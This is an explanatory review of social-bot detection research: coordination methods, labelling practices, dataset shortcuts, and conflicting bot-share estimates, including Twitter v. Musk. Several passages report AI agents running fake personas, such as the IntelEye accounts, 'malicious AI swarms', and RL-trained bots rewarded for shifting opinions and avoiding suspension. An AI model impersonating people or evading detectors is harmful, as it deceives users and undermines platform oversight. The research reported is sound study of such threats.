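In another case the trace was the username. Twitter users can change their usernames, and others can then take the old ones. A group of accounts that passes the same names around is more suspicious than one account that changes its name. Among 54 million records of accounts that people had looked up on Botometer, Pacheco and colleagues found 7,879 accounts that had shared names. One cluster of six accounts took turns with seven names, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and seems to have been raising money from both sides. Across the researchers' five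 case studies, the clusters contained a mix of likely bots and people.

A short time limit can do much to distinguish coordinated accounts from people who happen to share the same tweet. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021), which compares several such methods, describes a search for propaganda against the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation. The search linked accounts that had retweeted the same tweet within ten seconds of its appearance. Many people might share a tweet in a day, but few would do so that quickly, and hardly any would do so repeatedly with the same other accounts.

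### What gets lost

Methods that look for coordination can't find a single deceptive account. They might also have missed the Zurich researchers' accounts on Reddit, though there were several, because the accounts answered different people with different arguments. A reader who confided in one of them would have been deceived even if it had been the only one.

The methods can also flag people who have done nothing deceptive. Fans who agree to post a hashtag at eight o'clock leave the same trace as a botnet, and so do activists who paste a message a charity wrote for them. In the example above, A, B and C could be one operator's accounts or three strangers who downloaded posters from the same website. Cresci lists small, loosely coordinated groups of bots and highly coordinated humans as unsolved problems, and adds that nobody had yet proposed and tested a way for software to tell authentic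 from inauthentic coordination. Reading the posts helps, but whoever reads them then has to judge sincerity, which is no easier than judging automation.

Studying groups also requires thresholds. Researchers have to decide whether 0.5 is a strong connection or ten seconds is suspicious, and different choices produce different clusters. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser thought the move to groups was promising but warned about arbitrary cut-offs. Pacheco and colleagues prefer strict ones, which flag fewer innocent people but miss more campaigns. Strict cut-offs make sense for exposing a particular operation, but they are no use for estimating how much of a debate is organised, let alone how much is automated.

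Studying groups also takes a lot of data, because researchers need posts from thousands of accounts at once to find the traces those accounts share. Cresci and colleagues note that X stopped giving researchers free access in 2023.

### Agents that need not post alike

Coordination is easy to detect when the organiser makes little effort to hide it. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of groups of AI agents that work together and imitate how people behave socially. Such agents could share a goal while each writes in its own style and at its own hours. Filippo Menczer, a co-author, helped develop both Botometer and the coordination method above.

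*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies the idea to African countries, offers a stricter definition. The agents in a swarm keep fairly stable identities or roles, act on shared information, adapt to how people respond, and pursue a common aim with some autonomy. At the definition's most advanced level, they also revise their intermediate goals and redistribute tasks among themselves. Ordinary botnets don't qualify, and neither do campaigns in which people use AI to write the posts. A network of a thousand accounts run by agents, like IntelEye's, qualifies only if the agents also adapt and act on shared information.

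The definition requires both automation and organisation, and outsiders can't directly observe either. According to the paper, the components already exist, but nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely used.

Varied writing alone would not hide a swarm. The Israeli network that Meta removed in 2026 wrote a different comment for each post, but its accounts kept commenting on the same pages, which a researcher could use to link them. Most campaigns have to promote something, whether a candidate, a website or a rumour, and their accounts will have that in common. An operator could avoid this by spreading the work over months and many subjects, but would then lose the sudden, visible popularity that amplifiers exist to create.

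## Hard cases, human labellers and training data

Researchers can agree on every fact about an account and still disagree about whether it is a bot. The table below applies five of the definitions to seven cases. In column order, they define a bot as a program that talks with a person, a program or account that sends messages to many recipients, an automated account designed to pass for a human user, any account that software runs, and a program that chooses its own actions.

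| Case | Conversation | Mass sending | Imitation | Any automation | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service chatbot | Yes | No | Only if it poses as a member of staff | Only if it runs an account | Usually not |
| Wikipedia editing bot | No | No | No | Yes, if Wikipedia counts as social media | No |
| Labelled weather account | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Repost amplifier | No | Yes | Only if its profile looks like a person's | Yes | No |
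| Scheduled newsroom account | No | Yes | No | Depends on how much is automatic | No |
| Paid person running fake profiles | No | Yes, if only the volume of messages matters | No | No | No |
| Language-model persona | Yes | Yes, if it writes to many people | Yes | Yes, though a cyborg if a person approves each post | Only if it chooses its own targets and subjects |

Only the language-model persona could satisfy all five definitions. The paid person, whom plenty of journalists would call a bot, satisfies one at most.

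### What the answers depend on

An account can amplify posts with either a blank or a convincing profile, but it meets the imitation definition only if the profile is convincing. *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) describes nearly 1,000 convincing amplifiers from the 2014 election for mayor of Rome. A marketing firm working for one of the losing candidates used them to publicise his policies. Their profiles had invented biographies, stolen photographs and thousands of followers, and each account posted a few tweets a day, mostly songs, YouTube videos and quotations from famous people. Whenever the candidate posted a tweet, they all reposted it within minutes. Dozens of people tried to start conversations with them.

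The Rome accounts are also a hard case for anyone who defines bots by intent, which none of the table's five definitions does. A researcher who counts only malicious bots would first have to decide whether these accounts were malicious. The candidate's staff might have called them advertising because they promoted his own policies, while his opponents would have pointed to the stolen photographs.

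The newsroom account is hard to classify because it is unclear how much automation makes an account a bot. In *An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter*, Gilani, Farahbakhsh and colleagues (2017) used a low threshold, counting any account that "consistently involves automation" over the month they studied. Their labellers therefore classed CNN, BBC World and National Geographic as bots. They labelled 50 accounts with more than nine million followers and classed half of them as bots. People presumably wrote most of the journalism those accounts linked to, so a definition based on who produces the content would reverse many of these labels.

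The remaining difficulty is whether "bot" refers to a program or an account. A chatbot on a company's website is a program with no social media account, while a person paid to run accounts has accounts but no program. The distinction affects counting most when one program runs many personas. IntelEye, the Israeli company that handed fake accounts to AI agents in 2026, had about 1,000 of these accounts operating. They could be counted as 1,000 bots, or as one bot if a single system ran them all.

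### Bots that a person ran by hand

The political scientist Kevin Munger called his accounts bots in two experiments, although he typed the messages himself in at least the second, and Gorwa and Guilbeault report that he ran the accounts by hand in the first too. In the first, *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted* (Munger, 2016), he searched for Twitter users who had aimed a racial slur at somebody and used his accounts to tell them that this was unacceptable. The accounts posed as white or black men and had either many followers or few. The people he rebuked were white men or anonymous, and they used the slur significantly less only when the rebuke came from an apparently white man with many followers. Munger estimates that the 50 people who received that version used the slur 186 fewer times in the following month.

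The abstract puts "bots" in quotation marks only the first time, so a hurried reader could easily conclude that software had reduced racist abuse.

In October 2016 Munger used four Twitter accounts to rebuke 222 users who were abusing supporters of the other side in the US presidential election. The accounts were not autonomous. In a footnote to the manuscript, *Experimentally Reducing Partisan Incivility on Twitter* (2017), he writes, "I did all of the tweeting manually." He called the accounts bots "for lack of a better term", though "sockpuppets" would have fitted. The abstract of the published version, *Don't @ Me* (2020), refers to Twitter accounts that he controlled and doesn't mention bots.

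Munger worked hard to make the four accounts convincing. He created them in January 2015, had them make remarks about what to eat for lunch, and bought around 900 followers for each. These followers were probably much closer to bots than the accounts they followed. He used software in a different part of the experiment, to rank tweets by aggression so that he could choose whom to approach.

A program that sent the same sentence from the same profile would probably have had the same effect on the people Munger rebuked, which is a point in favour of defining bots by imitation. But the experiments can't show that a program could have done Munger's job, because he read the candidates' profiles himself and excluded people who seemed to be minors or were joking with friends.

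### From a definition to a label

Most detectors learn from labelled accounts, so whoever writes the labellers' instructions decides, in practice, which definition the detector will apply. *TwiBot-20* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in unusual detail. It defines a Twitter bot as software that controls an account through automated programs and Twitter's API, and aims to identify the bots with malicious goals.

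Between July and September 2020 they collected accounts by starting from users in politics, business, entertainment and sport, many of them famous, and following the links to their followers and the people they followed, up to three steps away. This produced 229,573 accounts. They then hired workers through the crowdsourcing company Appen to judge whether a bot ran each account in a smaller group. The workers were active Twitter users, and had to read guidelines that explained five signs of a bot with examples:

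- tweets that lack relevance and originality
- highly automated activity and use of the API
- links that promote phishing or commercial products
- repeated tweets with identical content
- irrelevant links

Only one of these signs is about automation. The other four describe spam, and a person who pastes the same advertisement all day would show most of them. The stated definition combines automation with malice, but the labels mostly reflect the older idea of a bot as a mass sender. Feng and colleagues also say that bots hide by imitating genuine users, but nothing on the list would help a worker recognise a bot that did this well.

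Feng and colleagues had five workers judge whether each account was a bot or a human, with "undecided" as a third option. They mixed in accounts that were clearly bots or clearly human, and trusted only the workers who got more than 80% of these right. If four of the five workers agreed, their answer became the label. Otherwise the researchers sent the account a direct message with a simple question and judged any reply by hand. They then examined the accounts that were still undecided and discarded those they could not agree on.

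Discarding disputed accounts makes the labels more reliable but the dataset less realistic. The disputed accounts are likely to include cyborgs, newsrooms and well-disguised bots, which are the cases where a detector would be most useful. Agreement is also weaker evidence that the labels are correct when all the workers have read the same guidelines. Gilani and colleagues had four students label 3,535 accounts, and all four agreed on between 81% and 96% of them, depending on how popular the accounts were. BotOrNot, a detector trained largely on spammers, matched the students' final labels only 43% to 59% of the time. The students' labels were not necessarily more accurate, because the students and BotOrNot had learned different meanings of "bot".

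Feng and colleagues also labelled every account that Twitter had verified as human, even if the workers had disagreed. Large news organisations generally had verified accounts, so CNN would be labelled human in TwiBot-20, but it is labelled a bot in Gilani and colleagues' data. A detector trained on both datasets would be trained on contradictory labels.

Feng and colleagues checked their labels by looking for traits that earlier researchers had associated with bots. As expected, the accounts labelled as bots tended to follow more accounts than followed them, and their usernames were slightly more random. This is weak support for the labels, because the labelling guidelines came from the same literature. One of their examples of a random username, @Abolfaz54075615, also looks like the names that Twitter generated for people who didn't choose their own. Contrary to the earlier research, the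 accounts labelled as bots tweeted less than those labelled as human. Feng and colleagues suggest that bots had come to tweet less to avoid detection. They may be right, but some of these accounts could equally belong to people who rarely tweet.

The share of bots is also oddly high. Feng and colleagues designed the collection to represent Twitter, where 9% to 15% of accounts were automated, according to a 2017 academic estimate. But in the copy of the data that a later team analysed, 4,646 of 8,278 labelled accounts, or 56%, were bots.

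A larger successor, *TwiBot-22* (2022), relies less on crowd workers. It uses expert labels for 1,000 accounts to guide weak supervision, a technique that combines many rough automatic rules into one label. Experts may well apply a definition more consistently than hired workers do, but they still have to choose the definition.

### How well people recognise bots

Hand labelling works only if the labellers can tell a bot from a person. Cresci and colleagues tested this by paying people on another crowdsourcing site to classify 4,428 accounts that the researchers had already labelled. People recognised 91% of the older bots but only 24% of the newer ones, which included the Rome amplifiers. At least three people judged each account, and the majority decided its label. The labellers were Twitter users with some technical knowledge. They earned ten cents for every five accounts and had to get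 more than 70% of a set of test accounts right.

The workers had a harder task than the researchers. Cresci and colleagues had labelled the newer bots by comparing every account with all the others, so they could see hundreds of accounts repost the same politician within minutes. The workers saw one profile at a time, which appeared to belong to someone who liked songs and supported a candidate. More careful workers might have done a little better, but they still couldn't have seen the coordination between accounts, which was the best evidence.

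Twitter had not done much better. Years after their creation, the newer bots were about as likely as genuine accounts to still be on the site, while only 25% of a batch of purchased followers had survived. But some older bots also lasted, including 89% of one group of spammers dating from 2009.

The earlier "Online Social Turing Test" on Facebook and Renren gave more encouraging results. Ferrara and colleagues report that its workers' pooled judgments almost never marked a real account as fake. But the average worker did badly alone, so catching fakes reliably still required some expert workers.

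More recent experiments have used bots that are harder to spot. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyses one in which Americans used a purpose-built social network for at least half an hour a day over five days. Software ran 80 of the 305 accounts and learned by trial and error. It earned rewards when its bots gained human followers or changed their opinions, and penalties when a detector suspended one. At the end of each day, participants reported the accounts they suspected of being bots, with a bonus for accuracy. Of the 225 people recruited, 86 took part actively.

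La Gatta and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of reported accounts that were bots with the share of bots that people reported. A perfect score is 1. Men scored 0.454 and women 0.435. If the calculation covers every account on the network, reporting all 305 would have given a score of about 0.42, not much below the participants' scores. The participants also knew there were bots to find, which people scrolling through a feed usually don't. Combining their reports with the predictions of AI detectors worked better than either alone.

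In studies with language models, people also miss bots and suspect bots that aren't there. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), researchers added a language-model bot to some participants' networks. Afterwards, 51% of these participants said they had interacted with a bot, as did 22% of the control group. Participants followed the bot and moved towards its views anyway, so suspecting it may not have mattered much to them. *SimSpark* (2025) describes simulated users that participants had trouble telling from real ones. When the designers left out the agents' social habits, participants spotted them easily. This suggests people rely on routine, which an operator can program, as well as on wording.

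### Why people see too many bots

People also accuse other people of being bots. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, asked 964 participants what percentage of social media accounts were bots, and the average answer was 31.9%. The participants then sorted 20 Twitter profiles, half of them bot-like, into bots and humans without learning whether they were right. Afterwards their average estimate was 37.8%.

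Yan and colleagues plausibly suggest that the increase occurred because people generalise from small samples. Someone who has just seen ten bot-like profiles out of 20 will tend to think bots are common everywhere. But the study had no control group, so answering the same question twice could also have had some effect. The participants also became less confident in their ability to recognise bots. Their initial confidence explained less than 1% of the variation in their accuracy.

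The study's results are less certain because the answers it treated as correct came from Botometer scores, the judgment of two researchers, and a majority vote among some of the participants. For profiles with ambiguous Botometer scores, the researchers relied on the other two. "Accuracy" therefore means agreement with these judgments, which were based on much the same things any labeller looks at, such as profile pictures, usernames, how often an account tweeted and how much of its content was original.

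Nobody knows the true share of bots, so it is hard to say how far the participants' guess of 31.9% overestimates it. Yan and colleagues compare it with Twitter's figure of 5%, the academic estimate of 9% to 15%, and Elon Musk's claim of up to 20%. Twitter's figure was for false or spam accounts, while the academic one was for automated accounts. Yan and colleagues define a bot as an account that software controls "at least in part", which could include everyone who schedules posts. The participants' guesses were probably too high for any ordinary meaning of "bot", but the size of the error depends on which meaning is used.

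The vagueness of "bot" also makes it a convenient accusation. Yan and colleagues cite experiments in which people more readily took an account for a bot if they disagreed with its politics. Labellers' biases of this kind can pass into the detectors trained on their labels. If most of the workers who label a dataset support one party, the detector could learn to mistake the other party's supporters for bots.

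The two experiments also gave different results on who is good at this. Among Yan and colleagues' participants, older people were slightly less accurate and education made no difference. In La Gatta and colleagues' data, people aged 35 and over scored 0.570, against 0.344 for younger people, and those with at most a bachelor's degree scored 0.542, against 0.068 for those with a master's or more. The lower-education group had only 14 members, so that gap is not a good reason to hire labellers without master's degrees, but the results don't support preferring younger or more educated labellers either.

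In October 2026 the Ukrainian outlet Texty revisited the Indiana University findings in *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* ("Why people see bots where there are none"). The article relies on Yan and colleagues' 2023 paper and reports no new experiment. Its example is a popular but unproven story that Ukrainian strikes on data centres had silenced Russian bots. Renée DiResta, a former research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory, attributes the story's appeal partly to people's weariness with manipulation and partly to the comforting idea that their political opponents aren't real. People who already believed that many of their opponents were bots would have had little reason to ask for evidence.

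### Detectors that need only one question

Despite these problems with labelling, detectors often score close to 100% on standard datasets. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, found that this is because a few simple tests can separate bots from people in most of these datasets. They used shallow decision trees, which sort accounts with at most four yes-or-no tests. On most datasets, the trees came within five percentage points of the best published results.

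A neural network had classified the accounts in Cresci and colleagues' 2017 data almost perfectly. Hays and colleagues got 98% of them right by checking only whether an account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake" and classifying those that had as human.

For their dataset, Cresci and colleagues needed accounts that certainly belonged to people, so they used ones that had given a sensible answer to a question on Twitter. The question came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters, in which an automated account replied to people who had mentioned an earthquake and asked them for details. This was a good way to find real people, but it meant that all the humans in one of the field's most popular datasets had tweeted about earthquakes and answered a bot.

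Other datasets have similar flaws. In TwiBot-20, checking only whether Twitter had verified an account gives 82% accuracy, against about 87% for the best detector. Feng and colleagues labelled every verified account human and started collecting from famous users, who tend to follow one another. In the data from Lee and colleagues' decoys, two levels of tests, based largely on the account's creation date, give 91% accuracy. Few spam accounts last long, so most that the decoys caught were new.

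A complex detector may learn more than these shortcuts, but the high scores can't show that it has. Researchers still treat such scores as the measure of progress. In *Social Media Bot Detection Research*, Rodič (2025) analysed 49 publications and found "achieve state-of-the-art performance" among their 50 most common three-word phrases.

If bots are easy to recognise with simple rules, a detector trained on some datasets should do well on the others.

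### Detectors on unfamiliar data

Hays and colleagues trained a detector on all their datasets except one, then tested it on the one they had left out. Accuracy fell from 80% to 52% when they left out TwiBot-20, and from 79% to 58% when they left out Gilani and colleagues' data. The detector kept its accuracy on two of the Cresci team's datasets, at 83% and 87%, but these share accounts with others in the collection or came from the same research group as others.

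The detector in this test used only a few numbers about each account, such as how many followers it had and how often it had tweeted. Giving a detector more information may not help it transfer. In a related test, Hays and colleagues trained detectors on one dataset at a time and tried them on each of the others, and using every kind of information the two datasets shared gave much the same results. They also think a more complex model, such as a neural network, is unlikely to transfer better, because simple rules already capture much of what the datasets contain.

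Some of the failure must come from the definitions. Purchased followers barely tweet while spammers tweet constantly, so a detector trained on one type will misjudge the other. Botometer's developers tried to solve this by training a separate detector for each type of bot. But when Hays and colleagues compared bots of the same type from different datasets, they could use simple rules to identify which dataset each bot came from. Even researchers who agreed on the type had collected noticeably different accounts, so a shared definition would solve only part of the problem.

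Feng and colleagues had already seen detectors fail on new data, but they concluded that bots had evolved between 2017 and 2020. Botometer classified 96% of accounts correctly in Cresci and colleagues' dataset and only 56% in TwiBot-20, about what one would get by calling every account a bot. Bots did change, as the Rome accounts show, but the labellers and their instructions had also changed, and the comparison can't separate the two causes.

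Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* that detectors still often get worse on data they haven't seen. They blame differences in the information each dataset provides and detectors' reliance on patterns peculiar to their training data. They turned the profiles in 15 datasets into text with a uniform layout and had a language model summarise each user's posts. They then trained a detector to tell bots from humans while penalising it for keeping any information that revealed which dataset an account came from.

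That penalty directly targets the kind of shortcut that Hays and colleagues found. Qiao and colleagues trained their detector on 13 older datasets and report consistent gains over other detectors on two newer ones, which is a much better test than holding back part of the same dataset. But the gains only show that the detector matches the newer datasets' labels more closely, and the labellers may have made the same mistakes as the earlier ones.

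In *Detection and impact estimation of social bots in the Chilean Twitter network*, Mendoza, Providel and colleagues (2024) trained a detector called Botcheck on the Spanish-language accounts in TwiBot-20 and used it to study Chile's 2021 presidential election. They found bots that supported some candidates and trolled others. They had good reason to build a new tool, since many studies of Spanish-language accounts had relied on detectors trained on English. One team studying Chile's 2017 election had even used Botometer's output as training labels, so its detector learned to reproduce Botometer's results. Botcheck was trained on human judgments, and Mendoza and colleagues checked its results in Chile separately. But its training labels still depend on the five signs on Appen's list and the rule that verified accounts are human.

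### After free access ended

Researchers could build all these datasets because Twitter let them download account data for free. Gilani and colleagues collected about 65 million tweets in a month. Feng and colleagues collected up to 200 tweets, 38 profile details and the list of connections for each user in TwiBot-20. Twitter, by then owned by Musk, ended free access to its API in 2023, and teams without a large budget could no longer collect data on this scale.

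The change also made old data harder to use. To protect users or comply with Twitter's rules, researchers often published only a list of account numbers, and anyone who wanted the account data had to download it again. Without free access, such a list is nearly useless. Even before the change, Hays and colleagues had left out two datasets of this kind because too much time had passed since their creation. It also became harder to find out what had happened to known bots. Cresci and colleagues had used the error codes returned by Twitter's API to identify suspended accounts. Botometer switched to stored scores that its developers had calculated from data collected before June 2023.

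Much of the public training data predates the language models that now write bots' posts. Every dataset that Hays and colleagues tested is from 2020 or earlier, and TwiBot-22 appeared some months before ChatGPT. A detector could do very well on all of them with almost no exposure to accounts like those Meta removed in 2026, which used AI to write a different comment for each post.

Studies on purpose-built networks, like the one La Gatta and colleagues used, don't need Twitter's permission or human labels. The researchers know which accounts are bots because they built them, but this also means that their design determines what counts as a bot. On that network, a bot was a program that posted, followed and liked to change opinions about subjects such as a wealth tax, and participants who wanted the accuracy bonus had to look for that kind of account.

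## How the definition changes the count of bots and their measured influence

Suppose a researcher knows who runs each of 1,000 accounts that have posted about an election, and how. Forty are openly automated, such as weather feeds and news alerts. Another 30 are automated but use invented names and photographs. On a further 30, the owners write some of the posts and a program produces the rest. Twenty more have invented identities, but people write every post. The remaining 880 belong to ordinary users.

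| What counts | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Automated accounts posing as people | 30 | 3% |
| Fake accounts, whoever or whatever runs them | 50 | 5% |
| Fully automated accounts | 70 | 7% |
| Fully or partly automated accounts | 100 | 10% |

The highest figure is more than three times the lowest, even though the researcher has made no mistakes. Similar figures can also describe quite different sets of accounts, as the 5% and the 7% share only 30 accounts. If one study counted automated accounts and another counted fake ones a year later, bots would seem to have declined even if nothing had changed.

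The measured share of bots also depends on whether researchers count accounts or posts. If the 70 fully automated accounts each post 20 times a day and every other account posts twice, 7% of the accounts write 43% of the posts. People who only read never appear in a collection of posts. If 440 of the ordinary users had posted nothing, the researcher would have seen 560 accounts, 12.5% of them fully automated.

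### Adding a detector that makes mistakes

In practice, researchers don't know which accounts are bots, so they use a detector. If 100 of 1,000 accounts are bots under the broadest definition, a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other 900 accounts will flag 80 bots and 90 accounts that people run. The measured share of bots is then 17%, and only 47% of the flagged accounts are bots. This happens because the 10% error rate applies to nine times as many accounts as the 80% detection rate.

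A researcher who knows how often the detector flags bots and how often it flags other accounts can correct the count. If *p* is the true share of bots, the detector flags 0.80 of that share and 0.10 of the rest, so the flagged share is 0.17 = 0.80*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*). Solving for *p* gives the correct share, (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10. Subtracting 0.10 from 0.17 removes the share of accounts that the detector would flag if there were no bots.

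The corrected estimate depends heavily on the assumed error rates. Assuming that the detector wrongly flags 5% of people gives 16%, while assuming 15% gives 3%. The rate also varies between groups of people. When Gallwitz and Kreil ran lists of known people through Botometer for their 2019 newspaper article, it flagged 12% of German members of parliament, 10% of Nobel laureates and 33% of the staff of the news agency dpa as bots. A debate full of journalists would therefore need a much larger subtraction than one full of politicians.

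A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more bots. If it catches 50% of the bots and wrongly flags 2% of the other accounts, the detector flags 68 accounts, or 6.8%, and 74% of them are bots. This makes it better for identifying individual accounts, but 6.8% underestimates the share of bots, just as 17% overestimated it. The same correction gives 10% for both thresholds.

A detector's error rates also depend on how a bot is defined. Suppose the 80 bots that the first detector caught were 38 of the openly automated accounts, 24 of the partly automated ones and 18 of the 30 disguised ones. If the study defines a bot as an automated account posing as a person, the detector has caught 60% of the bots and wrongly flagged 152 of the other 970 accounts, or 16%. Only 11% of the flagged accounts are bots under this definition. If the researcher corrects the count with the original error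 rates, the estimated share of bots is 10%, when the true share is 3%.

### Published estimates

Published estimates differ in how they define a bot, what unit they count and which detector they use. *Twitter v. Musk* (2022), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reprints a filing from the lawsuit between Twitter and Elon Musk that contains both sides' figures. Ferrara's 2022 survey summarizes the 2017 estimate by Varol and colleagues. Pew Research Center (2018) studied which accounts tweet links to popular websites. *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres, 2024) covers discussion of the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion, and *An Analysis of Socialbots Activities and Influence in Modern Japanese Social Media* (Ippa and Hashimoto, 2024) covers Japan. The most recent figure, from August 2026, comes from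 TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*.

| Estimate | What it counts | Method | Population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | False or spam accounts | People review about 9,000 accounts a quarter | Accounts that log in on a given day | Under 5% |
| Musk's lawyers | False or spam accounts | Botometer | Accounts visible in a stream of Twitter activity | 33% |
| Varol and colleagues | Bots, simple and sophisticated | Own classifier, several thresholds | Nearly 14 million active English-speaking accounts | 9–15% |
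| Pew Research Center | Accounts that can post with no direct human involvement | Botometer, 0.43 | Tweeted links to 2,315 popular sites | 66% of links |
| Ng and Carley | Any automated account | BotHunter | About 200 million users in seven events | 20% on average, 43% in US elections |
| Li and colleagues | Automated accounts | Botometer, 0.65, plus own models | 93,499 accounts discussing the protests | 48% |
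| Ippa and Hashimoto | Accounts that tweet and retweet automatically | Botometer, 0.5 | Three Japanese debates | 17.4%, 23.8% and 28.9% |
| X | "Inauthentic" accounts | X's own investigation | One suspected Chinese "bot farm" | About 200,000 accounts |

X gave no total to compare the 200,000 accounts with, so the figure doesn't show how common bots are. X said that only 200 of them had posted about American data centres and electricity prices, the subject that made the news. It didn't say who ran the accounts, how many people they reached or what the other 199,800 were doing. "Bot farm" might therefore mean software, paid staff or both.

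### Twitter against Musk

In 2022 Musk agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion and then tried to withdraw, partly on the grounds that the company had understated its number of false accounts. Twitter had told investors that these made up fewer than 5% of its "monetizable daily active users", roughly the accounts that log in on a given day through a service that can show advertisements. Its reviewers checked 100 of those accounts a day, using both private and public records. Musk's lawyers instead ran Botometer on accounts in the "Firehose", a stream of Twitter data. They reported that a third of visible accounts might be false or spam, and argued that this implied at least 10% of daily users were too.

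The two sides were counting different populations. Twitter replied that the stream included many accounts outside its daily user count and missed most of the accounts in that count, because most people who log in don't tweet or do anything else that appears in the stream. The lawyers' 10% would follow if about 30% of daily users were visible in the stream and none of the others were false.

Twitter's figure also leaves out accounts it has already caught. Techdirt's *If Someone Is Prattling On About Spam On Twitter* (2022) quotes the company as saying that it stops counting accounts once it judges them to be "spam, malicious automation, or fake". The estimate therefore covers accounts that got past Twitter's other checks, which the company said typically removed more than a million spam accounts a day. It need not include harmless automated accounts such as weather feeds.

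In his filing, Musk ridiculed the sample as less than 0.00005% of daily users. This was a poor objection because the precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population. With 9,000 accounts and a true share of 5%, chance would move the estimate by only about half a percentage point either way. A more serious problem is that reviewers may mistake disguised bots for people, and checking more accounts won't fix that. Twitter told investors that it had applied "significant judgment" and that the real number could be higher.

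The 33% figure, which came from Botometer, had worse problems. According to TheGamer, Twitter pointed out that Botometer "does not even purport to apply Twitter's definition" and had scored Musk's own account four out of five, marking it as a likely bot. Silicon UK's *Expert Questions Musk Twitter Bot Figures Amidst Legal Battle* reports that Kaicheng Yang, who maintained Botometer, told the BBC that the figure "doesn't mean anything". Like other Botometer counts, it depended on the score chosen as the threshold for a bot. Musk eventually bought Twitter, and no court ruled on whose count was right.

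### Why several estimates agree

Ferrara argues that the academic figures are consistent. In his 2022 survey, he lists seven studies, concludes that about 9% to 21% of Twitter accounts engage in spam, and calls the estimates "reliable and robust".

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the studies used similar methods and may share the same mistakes. Ferrara was an author of six of the seven, and the seventh, Pew's, used Botometer, which he helped develop. The survey also treats counts of bots, trolls and spammers as estimates of the same thing, although a troll may be a person and a bot may never send spam. Its summary table gives 99.4% as the accuracy or confidence of a study of the 2018 American midterms, but in the passage that the survey quotes, 99.4% is the proportion of accounts without a Botometer score that Twitter had suspended.

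The estimate by Varol and colleagues shows how hard it is to use published error rates. On their test data, the classifier wrongly flagged 15% of humans and missed 11% of bots. A detector with those rates would flag 15% of a population with no bots, and more if there were any. But their estimates for Twitter as a whole start at 9%. If these are simply the shares of accounts above a threshold, at least some versions of the classifier must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of humans on Twitter at large than in the test, so the measured error rates can't be used to correct the estimate.

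Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2018) explains how Pew chose its threshold, the Botometer score above which it counted an account as a bot. Pew's researchers judged 100 accounts by hand, and a threshold of 0.37 matched their judgments best. At that threshold, 82% of the accounts Botometer flagged were bots, and it found 86% of the bots. On 206 accounts that other researchers had labelled, the best threshold was 0.42, but Botometer classified only about 78% of them correctly. Pew settled on 0.43, close to the second result and to what Botometer's developers had recommended.

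The share of bots in Pew's data also depends on whether one counts accounts or links. Accounts above the threshold posted 66% of the links but made up about 43% of the accounts, or roughly 60,000 of 140,545. The 43% is inferred from suspensions. Twitter later suspended 5,592 accounts above the threshold and 1,634 of the others, and Pew calculated that the first group was 4.6 times as likely to be suspended. If Pew had counted only accounts that declared themselves automated, the share would have been very small, since just 636 profiles contained the word fragments "bot" or "automat", and some of those weren't automated.

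### Why other estimates are higher

Ng and Carley suggest using their 20% average as a baseline, so that a larger share of bots in a discussion would be a sign that bot operators had taken an interest in it. Their seven datasets cover several elections, the coronavirus, and the films *Black Panther* and *Captain Marvel*, and a different selection would have given a different average. The baseline is at best useful to someone using the same detector and threshold.

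Li and colleagues counted an account as a bot only if Botometer and at least one of their own models agreed. This rule should give fewer bots than either method alone, but they still reported 48% (the paper's counts give 47%). They applied the same rule to humans, so an account on which the methods disagreed apparently counted as neither. The percentage is based on 93,499 of the 122,130 users whose tweets they collected. Accounts labeled as bots make up 36% of all those users. Requiring agreement makes each label more trustworthy, but it also shrinks the denominator, so the percentage of bots can go up or down.

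In Japan, Ippa and Hashimoto examined tweets about the state funeral of former prime minister Shinzo Abe, the 2023 local elections, and a false story that a bakery was promoting crickets as food in return for subsidies. They concluded that bots had more influence in these discussions than in the 2016 American presidential election. An earlier study of Japan's 2017 general election, which did not use Botometer, classed 2,411 of 94,451 accounts as bots, or under 3%. Bots may have become more common since then, but the change of method could account for much of the difference.

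Ippa and Hashimoto's own data give reasons to doubt that all the accounts they counted as bots were bots. In the local elections, 229 of the 2,161 supposed bots that other accounts had retweeted were verified, and all 229 belonged to local governments, politicians or news media. They accept that these are probably errors. The most common posting rate among the retweeted bots was at most one tweet a day. They take this as a sign that bots have become more sophisticated, but Gallwitz and Kreil had already found that Botometer gives high bot scores to people who rarely tweet.

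Sometimes it is unclear whether a study counted accounts or tweets. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* reports that 29% of accounts discussing the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory were bots. Its counts of bot accounts, human accounts and accounts without a score add up to 120,118, exactly the number of tweets in the study. The 29% is therefore probably a share of tweets, unless every tweet came from a different account.

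### The same accounts with different tools

Estimates from different debates can't show how much of the variation comes from the detection method. That requires applying several methods to the same accounts, as Martini, Samula and colleagues did in a 2021 article comparing three bot detection methods in five political discussions. Li and colleagues cite the article in support of combining methods.

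A 2022 benchmark by Alipur and colleagues, which Ferrara summarizes, compares two detectors on accounts that earlier researchers had labelled as bots. The table gives the share of those bots that each detector found. The number after each detector's name is the threshold.

| Type of bot | Botometer, 0.5 | Botometer, 0.8 | Tweetbotornot, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared bots | 99% | 96% | 99% |
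| Accounts bought from sellers | 80% | 33% | 4% |
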